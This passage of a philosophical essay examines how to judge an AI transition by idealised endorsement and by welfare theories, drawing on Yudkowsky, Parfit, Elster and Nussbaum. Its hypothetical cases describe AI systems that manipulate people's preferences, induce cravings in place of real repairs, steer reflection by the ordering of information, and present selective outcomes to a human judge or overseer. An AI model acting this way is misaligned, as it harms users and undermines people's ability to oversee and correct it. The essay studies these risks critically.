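6. Look for wishes that the results share. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. Where humanity's development is unpredictable, the system leaves options open.
7. Apply people's own wishes about the method. If they would not want some of their desires to count, the system leaves those out, and if they would prefer another method altogether, it replaces itself.

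The system has to do part of step 7 early, because it must settle which of his desires Fred wants included before it works out what he wants built.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the actual person. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

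Yudkowsky wants the system to approve things less readily than it forbids them. Suppose people's distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them. Yudkowsky later moved his rules for weighing wishes out of the starting procedure because he feared they would make it too hard to correct. He regards the scheme as a first stage that might produce a constitution, a different AI system or nothing. He wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity turns out to want nothing coherent.

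### Why it seems to be out of an AI system's reach

Under idealised endorsement, the housing system seems to gain nothing by teaching families to remember their move to damp flats fondly. This standard depends on what the families would think if they knew how damp the flats were and how they came to have those memories, so changing their actual opinion doesn't affect the result.

Idealised endorsement also handles the piano lessons better than a strict rule against approval produced by the change itself, which would disqualify them. A pianist who learns exactly how her lessons changed her will probably still be grateful for them. Alice may react differently when she learns that her assistant's developers rewarded it for soothing her. Both women learn how their wants arose, and nobody has to decide beforehand which kind of influence counts.

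So an AI system cannot always meet this standard just by changing what people say or feel. But the standard is safe only if there is a fact about what people would approve of, the system cannot alter that fact, and someone can find it out.

### Whether one mind can compare its possible lives

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life, or whether to go into the arts or business. Each option would make someone a different person, with different loves and hates. Rosati asks how anyone can compare the pleasures and pains she would have as one of these people with those she would have as another. A full-information account defines a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything relevant. It relies on a single ideal version of her, who knows all the lives she might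 lead, to make the comparison.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel raises a difficulty for this ideal version. According to Murphy (1999), the objection is that the limitations the account removes play a fundamental part in shaping people's capacity to value things. Murphy compares this with a complaint by the philosopher Michael Sandel and others about John Rawls's theory of justice. The theory relies on an imaginary choice by people who lack particular ties, and these critics found such people too detached from the contexts that make decisions possible.

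An ideal adviser would have difficulty comparing life as a monk with life as a property developer. The adviser might read accurate reports of both lives, but a report doesn't convey what it is like to pray every morning for forty years. It might instead live both lives in turn, but a monk who remembers closing property deals has a different experience from one who entered the monastery at eighteen. Wiping the adviser's memory between the two lives would solve that problem, but it must eventually recall both lives to compare them, and it will do so with some third set of tastes. Its verdict could then depend on whether it prefers the quiet of the monastery or the risk of property development.

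Some philosophers ask what a person's idealized self would want for the actual person, rather than for herself. This avoids some odd results, since an adviser who knew every chess game by heart might be bored by chess but still recommend it to a beginner who loves it. But the adviser still needs a point of view from which to make the recommendation.

Idealised endorsement was supposed to settle comparisons that ex post endorsement could not, such as the one between the heavily and the lightly automated country. It can if one group is wrong about the facts, for example about how often the automated hospitals make mistakes. But if the two groups differ only in what they have come to love, full information may not change either group's judgement.

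### Why idealise at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions the reason for preferring ideal attitudes to actual ones. People check a watch's battery before trusting it because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a flat battery may be wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check the battery. Likewise, it makes sense to seek a well-informed, calm judge if there is an independent truth about value for her to discover. It is less clear why she should need to be informed and calm if her approval itself makes something valuable.

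Enoch's challenge leaves someone who judges the transition by ideal approval with two options. They can say that ideal approval is only evidence that the transition went well, but then the real standard is something else, as it was with actual approval. Or they can say that success consists in ideal approval, but then they have to explain why these ideal conditions are the right ones, and they can't answer that the conditions lead to the right result.

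The example of Fred's boxes partly answers this. Fred never wanted box A for its own sake, so correcting his mistake serves a desire he already has. This justifies adding facts when people have misjudged how to get what they want. It is a weaker justification for changing the person herself, for instance by making her more patient, unless she already wants to be.

*Normative Reasons* gives another reply to Enoch, using an analogy with colour. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, someone can reasonably insist on judging colour in daylight and with normal eyesight, because people already accept that a red coat may look brown under a street lamp. The paper argues that ordinary talk about reasons presupposes only that people can get them wrong, not that reasons exist independently of people's responses. Sobel also replied to Enoch, who answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the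 Hook* that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely let all actual responses count.

The colour analogy works because nearly everyone agrees on what counts as good light for judging a coat, but there is no such agreement on what counts as good reflection for judging a way of life. A lamp manufacturer who persuaded the public that street lamps give the truest light could change the accepted colour of every coat. Similarly, someone who persuaded the public to adopt a different standard of good reflection could change which ways of life count as approved.

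### The same facts in a different order

Even if people agreed that everyone should have all the facts, the order in which they learned them could affect the verdict. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether her town should let AI companions look after its lonely old people. On a scale from −10 to 10, her initial opinion of the plan is −2. Her reflection has two steps, and both seem reasonable:

- **Experience.** She lives with a companion for a year. She enjoys it, and this adds 6 points to her opinion as long as she counts enjoyment as evidence that the companion is good.
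- **Study.** She learns how the developers trained the companions to be liked, and considers a principle that enjoyment is no evidence of value when a product was designed to produce it.

Ruth judges the principle by reflective equilibrium, a common method in ethics in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. If the principle conflicts with a favourable opinion of 3 or more, she treats that opinion as a counterexample and rejects the principle. Otherwise she accepts the principle and stops counting her enjoyment.

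| | Experience first | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| Initial opinion | −2 | −2 |
| After the first step | 4, because she enjoyed the year | −2, and she accepts the principle |
| After the second step | 4, because she rejects the principle | −2, because she discounts her enjoyment |
| Verdict | Approves | Disapproves |

Both Ruths end up with the same facts and the same year of experience. The Ruth who approves thinks the other adopted a principle before she understood what it would make her give up, while the Ruth who disapproves thinks the other grew attached to a machine before she checked whether she should. Repeating the steps doesn't bring them to agree, because the approving Ruth will reject the principle again and the disapproving Ruth will discount another pleasant year.

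Even an ideal Ruth who considered everything at once would still need to know how much a plausible principle should count against a firm opinion, and which opinions were firm before she considered the principle. In the example, the order in which she considered things settled this. Without that order, something else has to settle it, and two reasonable people may choose differently.

The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that order can matter, not how often it does. On some questions every reasonable order would probably lead to the same answer. Ruth, for example, is unlikely to favour locking old people in damp flats after any sensible course of reflection. Idealised endorsement may therefore be good at ruling out terrible transitions but poor at choosing among tolerable ones. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a warning should need less agreement than a positive instruction.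 He would treat the two Ruths as a case of spread and leave the town's options open. That is sensible advice for a system that has yet to act, but it gives no verdict on a completed transition.

### Three ways to steer an ideal verdict

An AI system can influence the ideal verdict by changing the values from which reflection starts. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation has to climb from the "foothills" of a person's current self, but an AI system may have already changed that self. Suppose that years of friendly companion advertising have raised Ruth's initial opinion from −2 to 3. If she studies first, she rejects the principle because it now conflicts with a firm opinion, and the enjoyable year then takes her to 9. If she starts with the experience, she also ends at 9. Because the advertising leads her to approve in either order, an inspector who checked whether the order mattered would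 judge the verdict more reliable than before.

The same can happen to people's wishes about themselves. Early on, Alice might have wished to be someone who cared about her health even when she was hungry, and step 4 of Yudkowsky's procedure would have used that wish to correct her burger habit. If her assistant has also soothed away that wish, step 4 can't use it to correct the habit. The step might even strengthen the change if final Alice wishes she had never been so anxious about food.

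One remedy is to start from a record of people's values before AI systems had much influence on them, and to model how those people would change their views on reflection. This improves on scoring a system by people's initial preferences, because the modelled people can learn and change their minds. But it leaves out everyone born later, and somebody must decide whether to include AI systems in the modelled people's lives. They can't learn what it is like to live with AI systems unless the model includes some, and those systems could then shape their values.

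The choice of procedure can also shape the result. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers choose where the process starts, and that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different stable results. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", he writes. He would allow only a small search for a procedure that gives a coherent result. The search could vary how far the system extrapolates and choose between two orders of evaluation, but it would have to stop at a satisfactory result instead of looking for the best.

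He also gives programmers who dislike a result about three tries with different procedures. He equates this to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one of *N* equally available options carries log₂ *N* bits. A system free to pick from 1,024 procedures would have 10 bits, enough in principle to decide ten yes-or-no questions. It could use that influence without telling a lie or changing any living person, for example by putting Ruth's year with the companion before her reading.

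People might try to choose the reflection procedure by consulting their own preferences about how to reflect, but an AI system can shape those preferences too. Consulting their *idealised* preferences is circular, since they need a procedure to find out what those are. Yudkowsky recognises this problem and proposes working in stages. People who knew more and thought faster would choose a definition of wisdom, and the wiser people it described would choose the next definition. This avoids the circularity, but the result still depends on the starting point. The final group's approval of the procedure isn't much reassurance either, because a procedure that made everyone devoted to burgers would also produce people who approved of it.

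The third opening is the report of the result, because nobody can meet ideal Alice and everyone has to rely on whatever system models her. If the system reports that ideal Alice would approve of the burgers and actual Alice objects, it can reply that she would agree if she understood. Yudkowsky would not accept this reply from a human. He says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred objects, and that friends should not extrapolate beyond what a person would readily accept. But he thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent system, which may have to look further ahead.

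Yudkowsky guesses that the system would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophy instead of asking their extrapolated selves. He has a point, since a public that consults the system on every moral question will soon be unable to do without it. But it is also much harder to detect mistakes in a system that gives no reasons.

His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system starts and answer only yes or no. He is unsure whether the theory will require one. He also recognizes that the judge might be wrong to say no, since an American from 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress. The judge is an actual person with actual attitudes, who sees the outcome as the system presents it. A system that could persuade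 Alice could perhaps persuade a judge too, without lying, by choosing what to show first.

The standard therefore involves a trade-off. The further an ideal verdict is from what people already think, the more it may correct for the ways their attitudes have been shaped, but the harder it is for them to tell whether the verdict is theirs.

### Letting real people do the reflecting

A society could give people the time and conditions to reflect, rather than ask a machine what they would think after reflection. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted this idea as the "long reflection". In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes it as a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates the nature of the good life until it works out what the most flourishing society would be. The purpose is to reflect before taking irreversible steps.

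MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, his term for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future. He offers viatopia as an alternative to pursuing a fixed utopian ideal, since past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. It is also an alternative to solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little help in deciding, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

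A footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, makes the idea more exact. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome:

E[value of the society's future] ≥ 0.5 × V(best feasible).

The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Suppose it is worth 100. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. A society with a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth 5 has an expected value of 43, so it does not qualify. For people who reject using expected value in this way, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance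 of an astronomically bad one.

The definition does not mention anyone's approval, so an AI system cannot satisfy it merely by making people contented. It also counts a society's whole history as the outcome, so someone who thinks a benevolent dictator's seizure of power spoils everything that follows can give that history a lower value. But the definition uses the probabilities that "a highly intelligent and well-informed observer" would assign. People might have to ask an AI system what such an observer would think, and they would then depend on its report just as Alice depends on a report about her ideal self.

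MacAskill's provisional list of conditions is easier to apply. Some are goods that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The others help it choose and pursue its aims. The society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, cultivate people's ability and motivation to reflect, arrange deliberation so that better arguments win over time, help people realise what they value, and make these arrangements hard to overturn.

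An AI system could satisfy some of these conditions in name only. Many futures may remain possible in a country even if every adviser gently discourages all but one of them. Whether better arguments are winning depends on who judges them, and a judge whom the system taught to reason may think its arguments are better. Encouraging people to want to reflect also shapes their preferences, though probably in a good way.

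### Protecting a period of reflection from its assistants

People in a long reflection would have good reasons to use AI systems. They could ask for the strongest objection to their own view, a translation of a philosopher they can't read, or a forecast of what a policy would do. Forethought adds in a footnote that the reflection might not take long in calendar time, because superintelligence could do so much thinking. But if AI systems compress a century of argument into a month, people can follow very little of it, and most of the reflection will not be theirs. A slower pace also lets people live with a provisional answer for a while, which taught Ruth things she couldn't have learned from reading.

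To test whether its AI assistants were steering it, a society could have separate groups consider the same question under different conditions. Suppose it recruits twelve groups to consider whether AI companions should help raise children. Six groups try the companions before studying them, and six study them first. Within each six, two groups use one company's assistant, two use a rival's, and two have only human advisers. The groups do not talk to one another until each has reached a view.

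If the verdict depends on the order, reflection has not settled the question, and the society has a reason to avoid any irreversible step. If it depends on the assistant, one assistant may be steering people, or it may just be explaining the evidence better. The groups could help tell these explanations apart by exchanging written arguments and having human experts check the facts. If all twelve groups agree, the verdict is much stronger than one reached by one group with one assistant. It could still reflect something they all share, such as growing up with similar AI tutors, so the first exercise should happen while many people still remember life without such tutors.

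A society could also separate the jobs an assistant might do. A system that helps people reflect should not choose which questions come first, decide when they have reflected enough or announce what they have concluded. Its developers should not reward it for agreement or satisfaction, since that is how Alice's assistant learned to soothe her. For irreversible choices, the society could follow Yudkowsky's preference for caution by delaying a decision if a few independent groups object and making it only with wide agreement.

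These precautions take time, and during the delay people will die of diseases that a faster transition might have cured. States and companies that expect to gain by acting first will also have a reason to break off the reflection, so someone must be strong enough to stop them. If AI systems do this, people will depend on them both for advice and for protection while they consider it, and those systems may be able to decide when the reflection ends.

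## Welfare

Judging the AI transition by welfare means asking how well people's lives go for them. Who was in charge and what anyone approved of matter only so far as they made those lives better or worse. One reason to use this more direct standard is that people who die of a curable disease while their society reflects have lost something, whatever the society eventually concludes.

The best argument for the standard is that it explains why people care about control. On this view, control is valuable mostly because it lets people put harm right. Residents want a say over the town's buses because a bus service that nobody can correct may stop serving the hospital. If the buses kept serving it anyway, the residents would have lost little by giving up their say. Few people would call it a success if the residents kept full control and used it to make one another miserable.

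Welfare also looks harder to fake than approval, since a blood test would still be evidence against final Alice's burgers. How far this helps depends on what welfare is. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils her desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

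### Adding up satisfied desires

Desire-fulfilment theories appeal to people who dislike being told what is good for them. They also resemble how developers train many AI systems, since the usual methods treat people as having fixed preferences for a system to satisfy.

Parfit narrows the theory to desires about a person's own life. Suppose he meets a sick stranger, hopes for a cure, and never hears that the stranger later recovered. On the narrower theory, the recovery doesn't make Parfit's life go better. Deception can still harm people on this theory, because most people want not to be deceived, and a lie frustrates that desire even if they never discover it. A housing system that convinced families that their damp flats were dry would therefore harm them, even if they felt pleased.

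The simplest version, which Parfit calls summative, adds up the strength of every fulfilled desire and subtracts the strength of every unfulfilled one:

W = Σ (strength of fulfilled desires) − Σ (strength of unfulfilled desires).

Parfit tests the desire-fulfilment theory of welfare with an imaginary addictive drug. Someone injects you, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have a lifetime's supply, so you always can. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and the rest of your day goes on as before. You would rather not be an addict, and you always regret having become one, but this wish is much weaker than your morning desire for the drug.

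Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 9 and the wish to be free of addiction a strength of 2:

| | Desire for an injection | Wish to be free of addiction | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | None | +2 | 2 |
| With the drug | +9 | −2 | 7 |

Over a year, your life scores 730 without the drug and 2,555 with it. This theory therefore implies that the person who injected you has made your life much better, which Parfit finds implausible.

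The same sum gives an AI system a cheap way to raise welfare. Suppose a family wants a dry flat, with a strength of 8 a day. The housing system can repair the flat, or it can leave the damp and give the family a craving for a message that says "Good morning", at a strength of 9, twice a day:

| | Wish for a dry flat | Cravings for messages | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the flat | +8 | None | 8 |
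| Leave the damp, create the cravings | −8 | +18 | 10 |

Messages take almost no resources to send, and a third craving would widen the gap. Developers who reward a system for people's satisfaction at each moment add it up in much the same way.

Parfit argues against excluding desires that people would prefer not to have from an account of welfare. A man in great pain strongly desires to be out of that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire. An account that excluded his desire would imply that his pain is not bad for him.

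Parfit's own solution counts only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Considering the addiction as a whole, the addict preferred not to start and would now prefer to stop, so by this version the drug makes his life worse. The family would presumably also prefer a dry flat to a damp one with messages, if asked to compare them.

### Whether the sum is really at fault

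Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the drug case succeeds. It is hard to imagine someone who badly wants something, knows he is getting it and still wants it as it happens, yet feels no pleasure. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the man is much like someone introduced by a friend to a daily coffee. His wish to be rid of the habit may be no more reasonable than the guilt someone feels about innocent pleasures because of a strict upbringing.

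Heathwood also finds the idea of a global preference unclear. An addict's desire for this morning's injection seems to count as global, because the injection is part of his life and he is considering it as a whole.

His defence of summing is persuasive in the coffee case, because nobody would have much reason to complain if an AI system introduced people to a harmless new pleasure. It is less persuasive in the case of the damp flat, where the new cravings make up for a harm that the system could have repaired. A defender of summing can say that the family is still better off in total, but few families would accept this as a reason to leave the damp untreated.

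Parfit's second argument against summing compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures a day. If each day adds a little, the drab life eventually has the higher total. Heathwood again defends the sum. A life twice as long, with each year 95 per cent as good, seems clearly better than the original, and it contains 1.9 times as much good. Repeating this step leads to the drab life. After 45 steps, each year is only a tenth as good as at the start. Anyone who thinks the final life is worse than the first has to say which step was a mistake. Something similar could happen in a real transition if AI systems repeatedly offered people longer but slightly duller lives, and people accepted every offer.

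### A pill that changes what someone wants from life

The global version makes it harder to shape people's preferences, because an AI system has to change what they want for their lives as a whole. Alice's assistant may already have done this. Parfit's verdict on the drug depends on the addict's lasting regret, so it would not hold for a drug that also removed the regret.

Heathwood describes a case in which a billionaire offers you a "Brand-New Life" in a city you dislike, with friends you don't want and a career that bores you. You can never go back, but you will also get a complacency pill, which gradually makes you want all of it and stop missing your old life. Your present life is decent but has frustrations, and the new one would fulfil far more of the desires you would then have.

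The new life is better if we judge each life by the desires you would have in it, but the old one is better if we judge both by the desires you have now. The second method has odd results. It implies that a man who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if he did, is better off with his usual dull dinner. Its result also changes once you accept the billionaire's offer, because your present desires are then the new ones.

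Parfit suggests that when a person would be glad of whichever of two options he chose, the better one for him is the one he would be more glad of. If he would be very glad of an evening at home with *King Lear* and only mildly glad of a party, the evening at home is better for him.

Heathwood accepts that the Brand-New Life would be better for him, but he would still refuse it. He doesn't think this would be irrational, since a theory of welfare does not by itself settle what it is rational to choose. That may be right for one person's decision. But if we judge the AI transition by this theory of welfare, it could go very well by giving everyone a life that nobody would have accepted beforehand. Comparing how glad people are also favors whichever system can make them most glad.

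Appealing to the desire not to be deceived does not help here. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a similar pill that gives a man different attachments, which are easier to fulfil, while his beliefs about himself and the world stay accurate. Counting only well-informed preferences, as Fumagalli proposes in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, would not obviously help either, and it raises the difficulties about ideal reflection again.

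### Sour grapes

People can also lower their own expectations without a pill. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, uses the fox to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

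Elster distinguishes such adaptive preferences from those that other people deliberately induce. On his account, subjects become content with little because constant frustration is hard to bear. Their rulers may benefit, but that doesn't explain the contentment. An AI system could therefore shape people's preferences without persuading them of anything. If the housing system only offers damp flats, families may stop wanting dry ones, and an inspector who read every message it sent them would find no manipulation.

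He also separates adaptation from "character planning", in which someone deliberately changes her wants, as the Stoics advised. A person who plans usually tries to see more good in what she has, while one who merely adapts tends to run down what she can't have, and often goes too far. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, traces the difference to covert influence. The fox is necessarily unaware of what explains his change of taste, so he hasn't decided on the new taste for himself. This explains the fox's case well, but it would excuse an assistant that soothed Alice while telling her exactly how it was doing so.

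Satisfaction can even fall when people's prospects improve. Elster cites a finding from *The American Soldier* that men in services where promotion was more likely were more frustrated about promotion. One explanation is that good chances raised their hopes too far. Elster suggests another, that men who saw promotion as a real possibility stopped telling themselves it wasn't worth having. A government that judged the AI transition by satisfaction surveys might therefore rate it higher if it closed careers to people than if it opened them.

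Discounting every preference that people have adjusted to their options would be a mistake. Most people love some food because they grew up with it, and choose a career from the few they could realistically have. Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball. Her love of the game depends on what she can and can't do, but it still counts towards her welfare, and it would be insulting to deny that. The best defence of adaptive preferences is that many are entirely rational, and that we can identify these by asking whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. She has to reflect reasonably well, since people can endorse muddled preferences, but she doesn't have to know everything about every alternative.

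This standard gives the right result for the basketball player. But it would also count final Alice's burgers as acceptable, so it is little help in judging an AI system that shapes people's reflection as well as their tastes.

### When a policy changes people's tastes

Economists usually evaluate a policy by how well it satisfies the preferences people already have, but this doesn't work if the policy changes those preferences. In 1974 Herbert Gintis raised this problem for education. Schools help form what their pupils want, so it is unclear whose preferences should decide whether the schooling was worthwhile.

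Elster takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer prefers to stay in the countryside although he would earn more in a factory. By his present preferences, moving him to the city would be a loss. Sen points out that the labourer's reluctance may not last once he has moved. Suppose that on a scale of 10 he now rates country life at 7 and city life at 4, and that after a few years in the city he would rate country life at 5 and city life at 8. A method that uses only rankings gives no answer, because he prefers the country before the move and the city afterwards. A method that also measures the strength of his satisfaction compares his rating of country life before the move (7) with his rating of city life after it (8), and recommends the move. The same method would recommend that an AI system give people whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy.

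For Elster, it matters why the labourer's preference changed. If he learned what city life offers, his new preference deserves more weight than the old one, because he has tried both lives. If he merely got used to the city, it deserves no more weight. A rough test is to send him home. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something, but if he drifts back to his old preference, he had only got used to the city. A town could use this test by switching off an assistant for six months and seeing what its users want. The test isn't conclusive, because an addict's preferences also persist when he goes home, and someone who has learned a preference may lose it by learning more.

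Elster considers letting people try alternatives before committing themselves, but sees a drawback. Someone who spent alternate years of childhood in the country and the city would know more when choosing between them, but might have less character. A society whose members sampled many AI-assisted ways of life might face the same trade-off.

More recently, B. Douglas Bernheim and other economists have modelled people who partly choose their own preferences by adopting a worldview that affects how they judge their experiences. A trait they call "mindset flexibility" determines how much a person evaluates the future by the worldview she expects to have then rather than the one she has now. In this model, a very flexible person might accept the Brand-New Life, while a very inflexible one would refuse it. An AI system that made people more flexible would also make them more willing to accept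 whatever it offered next.

### Giving each self a weight

Instead of choosing between a person's earlier and later wishes, one can count both. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone facing such a decision should give a weight to each of her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. In a simple form,

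V(*a*) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(*a*),

where uᵢ(*a*) is the value of option *a* to self *i*, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose early Alice values a life of burgers at 2 and a life of salads at 8. If she lived on burgers, later Alice would value that life at 9, and if she lived on salads, later Alice would value that life at 6.

| | Early Alice | The later Alice it produces | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 |
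|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Salads | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Salads are the better option whenever early Alice's preferences have more than a third of the weight. Her preferences count, but she can't veto the outcome, which is an improvement on requiring both selves to approve. For example, a drinker who refuses treatment can't block it if his later gratitude is strong enough.

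However, the answer depends heavily on the weights. If every year of a life counts equally, and Alice spends one year with her original wishes and forty with her new ones, early Alice gets one part in 41 and burgers win easily. The faster an assistant changed her, the less weight her original wishes would get. Giving early Alice a fixed half prevents this, but then cruel or foolish opinions that somebody held at twenty also get half the weight for life. The comparison also works only if an 8 means the same to early Alice as to later Alice. Pettigrew's proposal is about how a person should choose for herself, and she can at least settle on weights she finds reasonable. A government judging the transition would have to set weights for everyone, including people whose AI systems had taught them to care less about who they used to be.

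### How lives feel

Hedonism avoids these calculations because it gives no independent weight to what people want. Neither Alice's early wish to be healthy nor her later wish for burgers counts in itself. Her welfare depends only on how her life feels, including during the years of illness. An AI system that changes her wishes improves her welfare only if she then feels better, whatever she reports. A hedonist who took the later illness into account might well condemn her assistant.

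The trouble with hedonism is that it justifies any method that makes people feel good. Suppose repairing a damp flat costs £20,000 and makes a family somewhat happier for a year, while tablets that have the same effect on their mood cost £50. For the price of one repair, the housing system could treat 400 families. A hedonist has to prefer the tablets unless they stop working or the damp makes people ill.

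On Parfit's own version of hedonism, such changes are easier still. He points out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy don't feel alike, but people want each of them while they are having it. Pains are experiences that people don't want. Heathwood cites certain drugs in support of this view. Patients who take them say their sensations are the same as before but they no longer mind them, and we regard these drugs as effective painkillers. So an AI system can remove a bad experience by changing the person's attitude to it. That is welcome for toothache, but the system could also treat loneliness this way, without giving the person any company.

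Towards the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. On Parfit's version of hedonism, the torment was better for him because he preferred it. But if an AI system had first removed his preference for thinking clearly, euphoria would have been better for him, because on this theory a preference about one's experience counts only while one still has it.

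Hedonists can reply that making people feel better is a way of treating them better, as when medication helps someone recover from depression. This is a good answer in many cases, and a transition that left most people miserable could hardly count as a success. But anyone who thinks the medicated families in the damp flats are missing something has to accept that a good life involves more than how it feels.

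### Lists of goods

An objective list theory specifies what else welfare involves. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity.

On a desire theory, deception is bad for people because they don't want it, so an AI system could make it harmless by getting them to stop minding. A list theory instead holds that people have reason not to want deception because it is bad for them, so it stays bad even when they stop minding. The same is true of Alice's ill health. If the list includes manipulation, some preference shaping is itself a harm, though somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation.

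List theories prevent an AI system from succeeding by making people content with less, but they may encourage it to improve people who never asked for improvement. Parfit borrows from John Rawls the example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns, although he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. A list that includes achievement implies that mathematics would be better for him. An AI system following that list might urge him to change careers, or might gradually change him into someone who loved mathematics.

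Parfit also discusses a hybrid theory, which Heathwood suspects Parfit found most attractive. On this view, a person's life goes well when she has things that are worth having and also wants or enjoys them. A theorem that bores the grass counter doesn't benefit him, nor does Alice benefit from merely enjoying what harms her. A music teacher who leaves her pupils loving music has given them something that is both worth having and enjoyed. The hybrid theory is probably the best account for judging preference shaping, since it can count good teaching as a benefit without assuming that every contented person's life is going well. It still needs a list of things worth having, and the monk and the property developer won't agree on one, since the developer might leave out devotion, which the monk might put first.

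### Being able to choose a good life

Sen's capabilities approach reduces the paternalism by focusing on what people are able to do and be. It began partly as a response to adaptive preferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that people who are very sick may sincerely say their health is fine, so their own opinion isn't enough. Measuring their health isn't enough either, because the approach also considers what options people have. A monk who fasts may be as thin as a man who can't afford food, but the monk could eat if he chose to.

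In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) supports Sen's approach but finds his general appeal to freedom too vague, because some freedoms limit others, some are trivial and some are bad. She proposes ten central capabilities, based on the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. A society that doesn't bring every citizen up to an adequate level in each of them is not fully just, however rich it is. She leaves each society room to specify the capabilities further, and each person free to decide whether to use them.

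A capability has to be real, not just legal. Nussbaum points to women who have the right to vote but face violence if they leave the house. A bus council that has the authority to order a new timetable, but can't find anyone to draw one up, lacks a capability in the same sense.

However, respect for choice reopens the gap that the list was meant to close. Final Alice can still order a salad any night, so she is doing fine if judged by her capability to be well nourished. A government that measured her actual health would notice the problem, but it would have to justify overriding her choice.

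Nussbaum's list also includes practical reason, the ability to think critically about how to live, which better describes what Alice may have lost. If the assistant has left her unable to think seriously about her own health, it has weakened that ability, even though she can still buy a salad. But if she can weigh the arguments and still chooses burgers, the capabilities approach gives no further grounds for objection.

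Nussbaum's list overrides some preferences. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and notes that her list includes things many people throughout history have preferred not to grant. She can hardly avoid this, because a list that changed whenever enough people disagreed with it would not protect people whose neighbours had learned to look down on them.

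### Revising the list with an AI adviser

Nussbaum accepts that any list should be "tentative and revisable", and past omissions show why. Feminists criticised the older human rights documents for leaving out protection from domestic violence and from sexual harassment at work, both of which her list includes.

AI systems could help a committee revise its list of what counts toward welfare. A system could read ten million complaints about care homes, which no committee could do, and might find that residents suffer from something nobody had thought to list. It could also identify contradictions among the members' arguments. A society that refused all such help would probably have a worse list.

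The same adviser could also change the list until it fits the society that AI systems have produced. Suppose a country adopts a list in which friendship means having at least one person to confide in, and 80 per cent of adults meet the condition. Ten years later only 55 per cent do, because many people confide in AI companions instead. The committee that maintains the list asks its AI adviser whether a friend has to be human. The adviser sets out the arguments fairly, and the members, thinking of their own AI companions, vote to drop the requirement. The vote raises the figure to 95 per cent without anyone having made a new friend.

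The committee may be right that the companions are friends and that the old definition was a prejudice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want everyone with a stake in the standard to agree on it, but here nearly everyone would. Neither the quality of the arguments nor the number of people who accept them shows whether the country has learned something about friendship or has only become used to having less of it.

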